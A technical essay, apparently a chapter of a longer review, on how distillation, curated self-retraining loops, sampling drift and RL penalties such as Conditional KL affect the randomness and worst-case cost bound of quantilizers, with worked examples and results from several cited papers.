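
The table shows this reward for outputs that the policy gives too often or too seldom.

| α | 100 times too likely | Exactly right | 100 times too rare | Unacceptable |
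|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.99 | 0 | 10 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.97 | 0 | 10 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.90 | 0 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | −1 |

At low α, an acceptable output that has become 100 times too likely gets almost as little reward as an unacceptable one. Near α = 1, it gets almost as much as an output with the right probability, so training does little to correct the excess. Because excess probability lowers effective q, training a quantilizer requires a low α.

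Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They trained on about 10,000 problems and kept 200 for testing. They measured accuracy, the chance that a single attempt succeeded, and coverage, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts did.

With α = 0.25, the model had the highest coverage of the methods compared and was considerably more accurate than the base model. With α of 0.995 or more, it matched the accuracy of standard reinforcement learning and usually had higher coverage. GRPO without a KL penalty was far more accurate than the base model on a single attempt, but the base model had overtaken it by the time each had 16 attempts. On one problem the researchers examined closely, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

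GRPO with a strong conventional penalty (λ = 0.1) also kept nearly all the hard problems solvable, as did the new method with α = 0.25, though GRPO's coverage was lower. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue that researchers have neglected other divergences as a way to prevent the loss of success over many attempts.

Coverage is only indirect evidence about the cost bound, because a policy that kept a single proof for each problem could have perfect coverage and no randomness. The researchers found that models with higher coverage used a wider variety of proof steps, but did not measure how much any proof's probability had risen.

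### Rejection sampling at run time

Low values of α preserve variety but produce more failures. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge this and mention corrections that also use the checker after training. The simplest is to draw from the trained policy until an output passes. This removes the failures but leaves the acceptable outputs in the wrong proportions. In the five-output example, it raises the probability of the concentrated policy's most likely output from 88% to about 90% and lowers effective q from 0.205 to 0.200.

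Rejection sampling can also correct the proportions. The system keeps each acceptable output with probability proportional to γ(a)/π(a), so it discards most copies of an output that the policy gives too often. If the policy can still produce every acceptable output, the kept outputs follow the filtered model exactly. The average number of draws per decision equals the largest value of p(a)/π(a).

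Rejection sampling works well when the policy is already close to its target. For the distilled quantilizer that follows its target 95% of the time and otherwise takes one particular action, it restores the effective q from 0.0017 to 0.01. This takes about 1.05 draws per decision, compared with 100 when sampling from the base model. The system needs the base model only to compute the probability of each candidate.

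An exact correction takes many more draws when the policy gives an acceptable output very little probability. Correcting the concentrated policy in the five-output example takes 8.8 draws per decision, while filtering the base model directly takes two. In the 10,000-action example, if the policy gives one of the 100 acceptable actions a probability of only one in a million, an exact correction takes 10,000 draws per decision, 100 times as many as the original quantilizer.

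If the policy no longer produces an acceptable output, rejection sampling cannot restore it. Suppose the policy still produces only 50 of the 100 acceptable actions. Rejection sampling can at best make those 50 equally likely, which gives an effective q of 0.005. In general, effective q after the correction is q times the share of the filtered model's probability that the policy still covers. For a policy that always takes the same action, that share is 1%, and effective q stays at 0.0001.

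A developer can't tell directly from the surviving outputs that others are missing, since all the survivors pass and their proportions look right. The developer can detect the loss by averaging γ(a)/π(a) over many draws from the policy, counting failures as zero. This average estimates the total base probability of the acceptable outputs that the policy still produces. If the average is 0.005 when q is 0.01, the policy has lost outputs that held half of the filtered model's probability, and the developer has to retrain the policy or return to sampling from the base.

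## Repeated retraining on curated outputs

Selection and retraining can also form a loop that nobody set up as distillation. The image generator Midjourney shows a user four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. A dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, and developers can train later models on them. Users of those models also pick their favorites, so each generation learns from the preferred outputs of the one before. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the long-term effects of this loop.

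### The update rule

In each round, the current model p_t produces K outputs and a chooser picks one. If r(x) is the reward of output x, the chooser picks x_k with probability

e^{r(x_k)} / (e^{r(x₁)} + … + e^{r(x_K)}).

With two outputs whose rewards differ by 1, the chooser picks the better one 73% of the time. The developer then trains the next model on the picks alone. If training copies the distribution of picks exactly, the next model is

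p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)·H_t(x),

where H_t(x) is K times the chance that x wins against K − 1 rivals drawn from the current model. H_t(x) is above 1 for an output that wins more than its share, and it can never exceed K.

When K is very large, H_t(x) is close to e^{r(x)} divided by the current average of e^{r}. After t rounds, the base probabilities have been multiplied by e^{t·r(x)} and rescaled, which gives the best policy under a KL penalty of strength 1/t. Each further round therefore effectively weakens the penalty, although no step of the process computes a reward or a penalty.

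### Why the model converges to the highest reward level

Ferbach and colleagues measure reward by w = e^{r}. Given K outputs with values w₁, …, w_K, the average value of the pick is Σw_i²/Σw_i, while the plain average is Σw_i/K. The pick is better by

Σ (w_i − w_j)² / (K·Σw_i), with the first sum over all pairs i < j.

The squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance, and Σw_i is at most K times the highest value, w*. It follows that

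E_{t+1}[w] ≥ E_t[w] + ((K − 1)/K)·Var_t[w]/w*.

The average reward therefore rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the reward's variance. Since the average cannot exceed w*, the gains over all rounds add up to at most w*. The variances therefore also have a finite sum, so they shrink to zero.

The proof shows that the model's variance in reward cannot vanish while its outputs are stuck at a mediocre level. The chooser favors higher-reward outputs, so the total probability of outputs above any given reward never falls. Near-top outputs therefore keep at least their initial probability, and the variance can vanish only if nearly all the remaining probability shifts to near-top outputs too.

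The choice depends only on rewards, so two outputs with equal rewards have the same H in every round and keep their relative probabilities. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to the base distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs and rescaled. This is the filtered model, with "acceptable" meaning "tied for the highest reward." The idealized loop therefore converges to a single output only if exactly one output has the highest reward.

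The theorem requires the base model to give some probability to outputs with the highest reward. If rewards vary continuously and no two outputs tie, the model instead concentrates on an ever smaller neighborhood of the best output. In one of their small experiments, the researchers gave all points within a certain distance of a target the same reward, to keep the model from collapsing to a point.

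### The cost bound after many rounds

Since H_t never exceeds K, t rounds can make an output up to K^t times as likely, as in iterated best-of-n. With K = 4, ten rounds can make it up to about a million times as likely.

Randomness is lost more slowly when the chooser only favors better outputs instead of always picking the best. If the chooser selects from K samples and the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, an output's probability can grow by a factor of at most K·e^R/(e^R + K − 1) per round. For K = 4 and R = 1, this limit is 1.9 per round, or about 620 after ten rounds.

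Ties in reward matter more in the long run. Suppose that in the 10,000-action example the top 100 actions have a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and K is very large. The table gives the expected harm in this case and in one where a single action among the 100 has a reward of 1.1 instead, if the harmful action is the one whose probability has risen most.

| Rounds | Worst-case cost, top 100 tied | Worst-case cost, one action ahead by 0.1 |
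|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 266 |
| 50 | 100 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,955 |

With exact ties, the loop approaches the 0.01-quantilizer and never exceeds its limit of 100. But if one action leads by just 0.1, it ends up with over 99% of the probability after 100 rounds, even though a chooser comparing two outputs would pick it only 52.5% of the time. A developer who wants to keep the quantilizer's guarantee therefore can't rely on ties in human preferences and again needs pass-or-fail scores.

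### Fixed and moving thresholds

Suppose a developer finds the score that marks the top tenth of the base model's outputs and trains a second model only on outputs that reach it. If training is exact, everything the second model produces also reaches that score. Filtering again with the same cutoff removes nothing, so effective q stays at 0.1 through any number of rounds.

If the developer instead takes the top tenth of the current model's outputs in each round, the threshold rises every time. Two rounds leave the top hundredth of the base distribution, and keeping a fraction q for t rounds leaves the top q^t. In the 10,000-action example, 1,000 actions remain after the first round, then 100, then 10, and after the fourth only the highest-scoring action remains, which is the one a maximizer would choose.

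A brief description such as "we fine-tune on the best 10% of samples and repeat" may fit either procedure. With pass-or-fail scores, the difference between the two can disappear. Once every output passes, all outputs tie, and choosing a tenth of them at random leaves the distribution unchanged. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as preferring shorter outputs, would narrow the distribution again.

A fixed threshold brings no further improvement after the first round, so a developer may want to raise it. Effective q is then the product of the pass rates. If a tenth of outputs pass in the first round and half pass in each of the next two, effective q is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The developer can set a minimum for effective q in advance and stop before falling below it. This calculation assumes exact copying, but training on a finite sample adds errors in the proportions of acceptable outputs in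 every round, and a fixed threshold does not correct them.

### Mixing in reference data

Another way to stop the compounding is to include data from a fixed reference distribution in every round. Let λ now stand for the weight on curated data relative to reference data, so that λ = 0.25 means one part curated to four parts reference. The update becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = (1/(1 + λ))·p_ref(x) + (λ/(1 + λ))·p_t(x)·H_t(x).

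A limit on the likelihood ratio follows from this rule and the fact that H_t is at most K. Suppose no output is currently more than M times as likely as under the reference distribution. After one more round, the ratio is at most (1 + λKM)/(1 + λ). This is no larger than M if

M = 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)), which requires λ < 1/(K − 1).

If the loop starts from the reference distribution, the ratio starts at 1 and so never exceeds M. With K = 4 and λ = 0.25, M is 4, and the loop's effective q stays at or above 0.25 however long it runs. Ferbach and colleagues state their theorem as a limit on KL, here ln 4 (1.39 nats), but their proof bounds the ratio itself, as the cost bound requires.

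The condition on λ means that curated data must make up less than 1/K of the total. Near that threshold, small changes in the mixture change the limit greatly. With K = 4, raising the curated share from 20% to 24.8% raises M from 4 to 100, and at 25% the formula gives no limit. If the curated share is a third and the chooser always picks the best of four, the update rule in the 10,000-action example leads to a model that gives the top action about 19% of the probability and has a worst-case cost of about 1,900.

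Mixing also improves the output less than other methods with the same guarantee. With K = 4, λ = 0.25 and a chooser who always picks the best, the model's average output settles at the 57.5th percentile of the reference distribution. With the same limit of 4, a single round of best-of-4 without reference data reaches the 80th percentile, and a quantilizer with q = 0.25 reaches the 87.5th. A developer who controls the number of rounds would do better to select only once. Reference data is more useful when nobody controls the number of rounds, as when successive models train on what people post online.

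In that setting, the developer has to be able to tell reference data from curated data. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web, already contains AI-generated images. If the supposed reference data includes samples selected in earlier rounds, the anchor moves, as in *BOND*, and the limit no longer holds.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that, under the same condition on λ, the mixed loop converges to one limit, whatever model it starts from. With K = 4 and λ = 0.25, the distance to that limit, measured by the difference in probability, shrinks by at least a fifth each round. They do not settle whether the loop always converges when the share of curated data is larger.

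### Experiments with CIFAR-10 images

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They started with an image generator trained on the 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, simulated choosers kept 2,500, and the researchers retrained the generator on those. The rewards came from an image classifier with 92.39% accuracy.

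In the first experiment, the reward was five times the probability that the classifier gave to "airplane." Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and the generator came to produce almost only airplanes. In the second, the reward was proportional to the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal, although the reward was not designed to favor any class. Three independent runs gave similar results.

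The third experiment used the confidence reward again but mixed in real images with λ = 1/2, which put a third of the weight on curated images. The class proportions stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then leveled off. The likelihood limit applies to this run only if K was 2, in which case no image could become more than twice as likely as under the reference distribution. A few images within each class could have become far more common without changing the class proportions, so stable proportions are not evidence of such a limit.

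In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) repeated the set-up for 25 rounds and measured the entropy of the classes. With one class as the target, entropy fell to 0.032 nats, compared with 2.30 for ten equally common classes. Variation among images of the same class also fell, to 0.05 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.72 with two target classes. In the idealized loop, airplanes that the classifier rates equally would keep their relative frequencies. The real loop seems to have lost much of that variety, either because small differences in reward added up or because training was imperfect.

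### Choosers who disagree

All these results assume that every chooser has the same reward function. Zhao and colleagues add a random term to each candidate's reward to represent differences in taste between people and inconsistency in one person's choices. If this term has the same distribution for every output, the collapse is slower, but the loop still converges to the highest reward level.

The end point can change if people disagree more about some outputs than others. For very large K, the output that takes over is the one with the highest average e^{reward}, which gives extra weight to high rewards. Suppose everyone gives output A a reward of 1, while the rewards for B are normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1. The average e^{reward} is e^{1} for A and e^{1.1} for B, so B takes over even though its average reward is lower.

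Zhao and colleagues also prove that the limit is unstable without reference data. If some outputs score just below the top, a small change in rewards can move all the final probability to outputs that previously had none. Reference data limits this effect when λ is below 1/(K − 1). For example, when K = 4 and λ = 0.25, changing every reward by at most 0.1 shifts at most 10% of the probability, no matter how many rounds there are.

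The outcome is different when choosers belong to groups with distinct tastes. In the model of Falahati and colleagues, each choice uses a reward function drawn at random from several. As the first group's favorites become common, they increasingly compete with each other, so each gains less from being chosen. The second group's favorites are rare and gain a lot whenever that group chooses. This feedback keeps both sets in the trained model's outputs. If the tastes differ enough, each set's share ends up close to the fraction of choices its group makes. In Zhao's model, the random terms are independent across candidates and average out to a single ranking, so this feedback doesn't arise.

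On CIFAR-10, two target classes with equal influence gave a class entropy of 1.098 nats, and five gave 1.687. When influence was unequal, with one preference governing 30% of the choices and the other 70%, entropy was only 0.036 nats, about the same as with a single preference. A mixture of two classes in those proportions would have an entropy of 0.61 nats, so the class favored by the minority preference had nearly disappeared, contrary to the idealized theory.

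The researchers also retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds on selections from 500 of its own answers per round. Choosing only for helpfulness made the answers less safe, and choosing only for safety made them less helpful. Alternating between the two at random kept both scores competitive. About 60% of the word pairs in the answers from the model trained this way were distinct, compared with 47–49% for the models trained only for helpfulness or only for safety.

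Keeping several groups' favorites preserves variety but not the cost bound. Suppose the base model chooses uniformly among 10,000 actions. One group likes 100 of them equally, a second group likes only one other action, and each group makes half the choices. If the groups' tastes are well separated, the single action ends up with half the probability, which makes it 5,000 times as likely as under the base model. A filtered model that accepted all 101 actions would make it only about 99 times as likely.

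Curators may also act in sequence, as when a company filters outputs before the public shares its favorites. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) finds that if the two have any top-rated outputs in common, only those survive. Otherwise, the survivors are the company's favorites that the public likes best. The company's advantage comes partly from the model's setup, in which each new generation trains directly on the company's picks, while the public's picks only join the pool of data.

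*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes retraining when users' preferences drift toward whatever the model currently produces. Without reference data, any output with distinctive features can take over completely if the model and its users start out close enough to it. The final output may therefore reflect an early lead rather than what people originally wanted. With enough reference data, the retraining loop has a single stable end point.

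Some choosers may be hostile, for example if a competitor pays people to pick bad outputs. Wei and Zhang (2025) show in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* that, with such choosers, adding real data no longer guarantees that genuine users will be better off than with the original model. The limit on the likelihood ratio still holds however people choose, because its proof requires only that each pick comes from K draws. With K = 4 and λ = 0.25, people who picked the most harmful output whenever they could would make that output at most four times as likely as under the reference distribution.

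## Retraining on a model's own samples without selection

A model retrained on its own samples can lose its randomness even without the selection used in the loops described so far, because a finite sample rarely matches the exact proportions of the distribution it came from.

### Drift in a resampling loop

Suppose that in each round a developer draws m samples from the current distribution and uses their frequencies as the next distribution. An output with probability p appears pm times on average, so its expected probability stays at p. But variety falls. Two draws from the new distribution have a 1/m chance of landing on the same sample, in which case they match. Otherwise they land on separate samples, which differ as often as two draws from the old distribution did. If D_t is the chance that two draws differ after t rounds, then

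E[D_t] = D_0·(1 − 1/m)^t.

With m = 100, the expected chance halves in about 69 rounds.

Population geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that Wright–Fisher exactly describes a simple text model that learns word frequencies entirely from its own output. A word with probability p is missing from m samples with probability (1 − p)^m, and once missing it never returns. Rare words therefore usually disappear first, even though nothing selects against them.

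Suppose m = 100 and the loop starts from the exact 0.01-quantilizer in the 10,000-action example, which takes each of its 100 actions 1% of the time. The first round eliminates about 37 actions on average. The most common remaining action typically has a probability of about 4%, so effective q falls from 0.01 to about 0.0025. The loop takes roughly 200 rounds, on average, to reach a single action.

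Each of the 100 actions is equally likely to be the survivor, so this is random collapse. The limit on expected cost still holds when judged before training, but the outcome is fixed afterwards. The danger from repeated actions grows long before the collapse is complete. If the costly action is among the 100, the chance of taking it twice in a row rises from 0.01% at the start to about 0.5% after 69 rounds.

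### Sampling noise in gradient training

Neural networks learn through small changes to their parameters, called gradient steps, and do not copy frequencies exactly. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which a model draws samples, takes a step that makes those samples more likely, and repeats. This is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every answer. Because the samples come from the model itself, the possible steps average to zero and the expected parameters stay the same. The expected probabilities also stay the same, to first order in the step size.

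Expected entropy can still fall because sampling noise accumulates. The theorem requires entropy to be concave in the model's parameters along every possible step. This means the entropy curve never bends upward, so steps that average to zero cannot raise expected entropy. If entropy is strictly concave and the steps vary, expected entropy falls. The guaranteed fall per step is proportional to the square of the step size and inversely proportional to the number of samples.

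Entropy is always concave in the output probabilities, but not always in the model's parameters. One example is a policy with two outputs and one parameter, z, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Its entropy is concave in z only when z·tanh(z/2) is below 1, which is when the more likely output has a probability below about 82%. Above 82%, small changes in z that average to zero slightly raise expected entropy. The theorem therefore does not prove that every model keeps concentrating until one output is left.

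The first-order result about probabilities also has an error proportional to the square of the step size, the same order as the fall in entropy. In the two-output policy, this error favors the rarer output. If that output is the costly one, expected cost can rise slowly over many steps. Gradient training therefore preserves expected cost only approximately, unlike the resampling loop, which preserves it exactly.

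To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on its own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used plain gradient steps and went through the problems twice. Entropy fluctuated from step to step but trended downward in the long run.

They then gave every answer a reward of −1, so that each step made the sampled answers less likely. The steps still average to zero, so the theorem's prediction is the same under the same condition, even though lowering likely answers most often would seem to flatten the distribution. Entropy again fell in the long run. Small rises were more common, but the larger drops outweighed them. All the runs used the same random seed, so it is hard to tell from them how much the trend varies.

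The noise accumulates because each round trains the model on samples from its own latest version. If the samples came from a fixed teacher instead, later samples would tend to correct earlier sampling errors. A developer distilling a quantilizer can therefore avoid this drift by drawing new examples from the original selection procedure, though this requires more sampling.

The same drift can occur in reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards, because all correct answers earn the same reward. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds that GRPO preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers on average, but that small batches can still make them drift. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) argues instead that GRPO amplifies chance imbalances among correct answers, much as Sinha and colleagues found for plain reward maximization, so the collapse would not be purely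 random.

### Training that only looks neutral

Some training methods favor certain outputs even when the rewards don't. GRPO usually limits, or clips, how far an update can change a token's probability. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with clipping and completely random rewards, and entropy fell in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

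This happens because language models are often nearly certain of the next token. A token with a probability of 90% cannot become 20% more likely, so an upper limit of 20% never affects it. The limit restricts increases only for less likely tokens, which lowers entropy. A lower limit prevents large decreases in those tokens' probabilities, which raises entropy, but with both limits at 20%, the upper one had the larger effect. When Park and colleagues started from an untrained network, whose probabilities were nearly even, entropy stayed roughly constant.

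How a system samples can have a similar effect. Many systems sample only from the most likely next tokens. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove that if training ignores this restriction, rewarding every sample equally lowers entropy to first order. Sampling at a temperature below 1, which also favors likely tokens, has the same effect, while a temperature above 1 raises entropy. In their survey, seven of the 55 training systems and published recipes that disclosed how they sampled had an uncorrected mismatch between sampling and training.

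Truncated sampling can weaken the cost bound considerably. If a sampler keeps only the top 95% of the probability at each token, one round of retraining that copies the sampler perfectly can make a 200-token output up to 28,500 times as likely. If it keeps 99% on average, as Wang and colleagues measured in one experiment, the factor would be about 7.5. Separate runs would also tend to shift toward the same outputs, so the argument that random collapse preserves expected cost does not apply.

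Calculating training probabilities over the same restricted set of tokens as the sampler removed almost all of the effect in the experiments. A common alternative, reweighting each token by the ratio of its training and sampling probabilities, left 98% of it. Some developers, however, want the change in distribution. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) fine-tunes a model on its own unchecked programs, sampled at an altered temperature, to make it better at programming.

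### Fresh samples and Conditional KL

Adding fresh samples from the original distribution in every round stops the drift from running to completion. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, derives how much variety this keeps. If each round combines f fresh samples with m samples from the current model, the chance that two draws differ settles at

D = D*·f(2m + f − 1)/(m + 2mf + f²),

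where D* is the chance under the original distribution. When m is much larger than f, this is close to D*·2f/(2f + 1), so the number of fresh samples matters, not their share of the data. One per round keeps two-thirds of the original chance, and ten keep 95%.

A quantilizer can lose much of its randomness even when the chance that two decisions differ stays at 95% of its original value. With 100 equally likely actions, two decisions match 1% of the time before retraining. Retraining with ten fresh samples per round raises this to about 6%, the same rate as choosing among only 17 or 18 equally likely actions. The fresh samples must also come from the original quantilizer, and each takes about 100 base-model draws when q = 0.01.

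Gilestro found that some trained networks lose variety more slowly than this model predicts and others lose it faster. Two small sequence-generating networks lost it more slowly because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. This could reduce effective q to zero if the base distribution never produces those items. An image generator lost variety faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. It kept all thirty when about 10% of its training data were real images.

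Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy for reinforcement learning, called **Conditional KL**. An ordinary KL penalty discourages any departure from the reference model, including an increase in the share of correct answers. Conditional KL compares the two models only on their correct answers:

KL(π⁺‖γ⁺),

where π⁺ and γ⁺ are the trained and reference models restricted to correct answers and rescaled. To estimate it, training calculates how much the log probability of each correct answer has risen, then subtracts the average rise among the correct answers in the same group. If all correct answers become more likely by the same factor, there is no penalty. The estimate needs at least two correct answers per group.

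This penalty suits a quantilizer well. If "correct" means "above the cut-off," γ⁺ is the filtered model, so the penalty acts directly on errors in the proportions of acceptable actions. But like ordinary KL, it can be small even when probability is dangerously concentrated. It is only 0.06 nats for the distilled quantilizer that takes a favorite action an extra 5% of the time and has a worst-case cost of 595.

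The method also puts no limit on incorrect answers. A policy could take acceptable actions in exactly the right proportions 95% of the time and the same unacceptable action the other 5%. Its Conditional KL would be zero, even though that action would be 500 times as likely as under the base distribution. Rejection sampling would remove this problem.

Huang and colleagues compared the two penalties by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. Conditional KL with a weight of 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with a weight of 0.3, and it gave consistently higher accuracy over 20 passes through the data. On Apex 2025, a much harder problem set, the model trained without a penalty collapsed severely. Models trained with Conditional KL generally did better over many attempts than those trained with ordinary KL of similar strength.

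The comparison measured the entropy of correct answers separately because incorrect answers usually had several times as much entropy. Total entropy therefore falls as a model becomes more accurate, even if its correct answers stay as varied as before.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Under random drift, the chance that an output becomes the only one the model produces equals its initial probability. Rewarding agreement makes the outcome much more predictable. The model answers the same question several times and receives a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one, so this training doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

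*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the policy converges geometrically to the initial majority answer, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability. If a KL penalty of strength β keeps each round's policy near the previous one, the best policy for that round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% probability reaches 99% after five such rounds. Real training takes only one step toward the best policy in each round, so it moves more slowly.

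Under pure resampling, an answer that starts at 40% has a 40% chance of eventually being the only one left. Under the theorem's assumptions, majority training always selects it. The final policy is the filtered model that accepts only that answer, so its effective q is 0.4. That is high, but the policy now always gives the majority answer, even if it is wrong. In the 10,000-action example there is no initial majority, so one would first have to arise by chance during sampling.

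In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, majority training at first matched training on known correct answers, but later accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. Even with the most stable settings that He and colleagues found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

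A strong enough pull toward variety can prevent this collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes a reward for agreement combined with a pull toward equal probabilities for all n answers. If the pull's strength is below 1/n, the initially most likely answer almost always comes to dominate. If it is above n/(4(n − 1)), the policy always becomes uniform. Between these thresholds, which are 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

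In a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but it lowered accuracy on a single attempt. For a quantilizer, a pull toward equal probabilities has the same drawback as MARA.

### Selecting training texts by entropy rate

Selection can also favor variety directly. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on its own writing for six generations. Each generation produced 80 documents, and 40 of them were used to train the next. In one chain, Mitchell chose the 40 at random within each subject area. In another, he or she chose those with the highest **entropy rate**, a measure of how unpredictable a text is given what came earlier in it. The estimate is based on repeated stretches of words, so it requires only the text, not the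 model's probabilities.

After six generations, documents from the randomly selected chain had an entropy rate of 0.79 bits per word, compared with 1.43 for the filtered chain. The filtered chain's documents also had 42% more distinct three-word sequences, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition. Choosing texts by the model's own uncertainty did not significantly improve any of these last three measures.

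Filtering slowed the loss but did not stop it. The texts the filter chose from the original model's output averaged 3.98 bits per word. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell from 73% to about 65% with or without filtering, and scores on two other tests did not differ significantly between the chains.

The entropy rate measures variety within a document, but a quantilizer depends on variety between draws. A model that always wrote the same unrepetitive document would score well on entropy rate and have no randomness. The filter also favors some outputs over others. If each round kept the top half of the samples and the model copied them exactly, six rounds could make a document up to 64 times as likely as under the original model.

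## Agents and reasoning models trained on selected successes

A computer-use agent operates software by clicking and typing. Because each output is an action, variety between draws is easier to measure than for a model that writes documents. In *ENVS*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent on successes found by search. Like Carey's game-playing agents, it learns single steps from whole successful attempts, but these are chosen by a pass-or-fail check instead of a ranking by score.

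### How ENVS selects actions

The agent works on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs that run on virtual machines. After each attempt, an automatic checker tests whether the task is done. The base policy is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that receives screenshots and outputs mouse and keyboard actions.

At each step, the search draws 32 candidate actions from the base policy, which stays fixed throughout. It groups them by rough features, such as the type of action and the part of the screen clicked or the text typed, and keeps up to three of the largest groups. The current machine carries out an action from the largest group. For each other group it keeps, a new virtual machine repeats the earlier steps and then takes an action from that group.

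Zhou and colleagues discarded every branch that failed the final check and split the successful ones into single steps. They trained the base policy to imitate those steps in one pass through the data, giving extra weight to tasks the search rarely solved.

This procedure roughly limits how far one step can depart from the base policy. Every surviving group appeared at least once in 32 draws, so a policy that copied the data exactly would make the group at most about 32 times as likely at that step. Zhou and colleagues use the same reasoning to limit the KL divergence to about five bits, and they call it a heuristic. Rare actions can exceed the limit. An action with a true probability of one in 1,000 has a 3% chance of appearing in 32 draws, and if it survives, it can become hundreds of times as likely. The limits also multiply across steps, so three steps in a row allow a factor of about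 33,000.

The groups are also approximate. Two clicks a few pixels apart may fall in the same group even though one lands on "Save" and the other on "Don't save".

### Action entropy before and after training

Zhou and colleagues measured the entropy of the agent's actions in 54 states held out from training. They drew eight actions per state from each policy and grouped the actions by type and screen position. The comparison agent learned through ARPO, a variant of GRPO that replays past successes, with no KL penalty. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

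| Policy | Action entropy (bits) | Solved, 86 training tasks | Solved, 214 other tasks | Solved, all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.282 | 73.3% | 2.3% | 22.7% |
| ARPO | 0.887 | 81.4% | 4.7% | 26.7% |
| ENVS | 1.640 | 87.2% | 7.5% | 30.3% |

ARPO, which uses reinforcement learning, and ENVS both solved more tasks than the base policy, but ARPO narrowed the choice of actions while ENVS widened it. The entropies are equivalent to choosing among about 2.4 equally likely actions for the base policy, 1.9 for ARPO and 3.1 for ENVS.

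Branching can explain the rise in entropy for ENVS. A policy that copies its training data perfectly has the same entropy as the data. That entropy is zero if the data contain a single action for a state, as with one stored winner per prompt. With three equally common actions, it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, more than the base policy has in many states.

But higher entropy does not mean a better cost bound. Suppose the base policy chooses among three actions, all of which lead to success.

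| Policy | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) | Effective q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 1 |
| Trained on all three equally | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.30 |
| Trained on A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Trained on C alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Training on three branches gives the highest entropy, but it makes C more than three times as likely as under the base policy. Training on A alone removes all randomness, yet it has a better effective q than training on three branches because the base policy already favored A. Keeping several branches mainly protects against settling on a rare action. To match a quantilizer, the training data would also have to keep the branches in their original proportions.

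The measured entropy of 1.640 bits is higher than a policy could reach by copying three groups exactly in every state. The true entropy is probably higher still, because small samples tend to underestimate it. Some of the added randomness must therefore come from imperfect copying, generalization to new states, or a difference between the groupings used in the search and in the test. Eight draws per state are too few to show whether this randomness went to actions that the base policy rarely takes.

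The experiment also does not isolate the effect of branching, because it compares ENVS with reinforcement learning rather than with the same search limited to one branch. *MusaCoder*'s results with single and multiple stored programs support the explanation. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat training with several random seeds for every method.

The ENVS-trained policy took more varied actions, but its score fell from the base policy's 14.8% to 1.9% on a test of whether the model declines when it should. A version trained with pop-ups and other interruptions scored 16.7% and had an action entropy of 1.729 bits.

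### How selection alone can raise entropy

Entropy can rise during training even without branching. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models a policy as a distribution over strategies. Strategy j starts with probability w₀(j) and has an average success rate of f(j). Idealized reinforcement learning for a time t multiplies each starting probability by e^{t·f(j)} and rescales. The entropy of the strategies then changes at the rate

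dH/dt = −Cov(f, ln w₀) − t·Var(f),

where the covariance and variance are taken under the current policy. The variance term always lowers entropy or leaves it unchanged. The covariance term raises entropy when the more successful strategies were rare to begin with.

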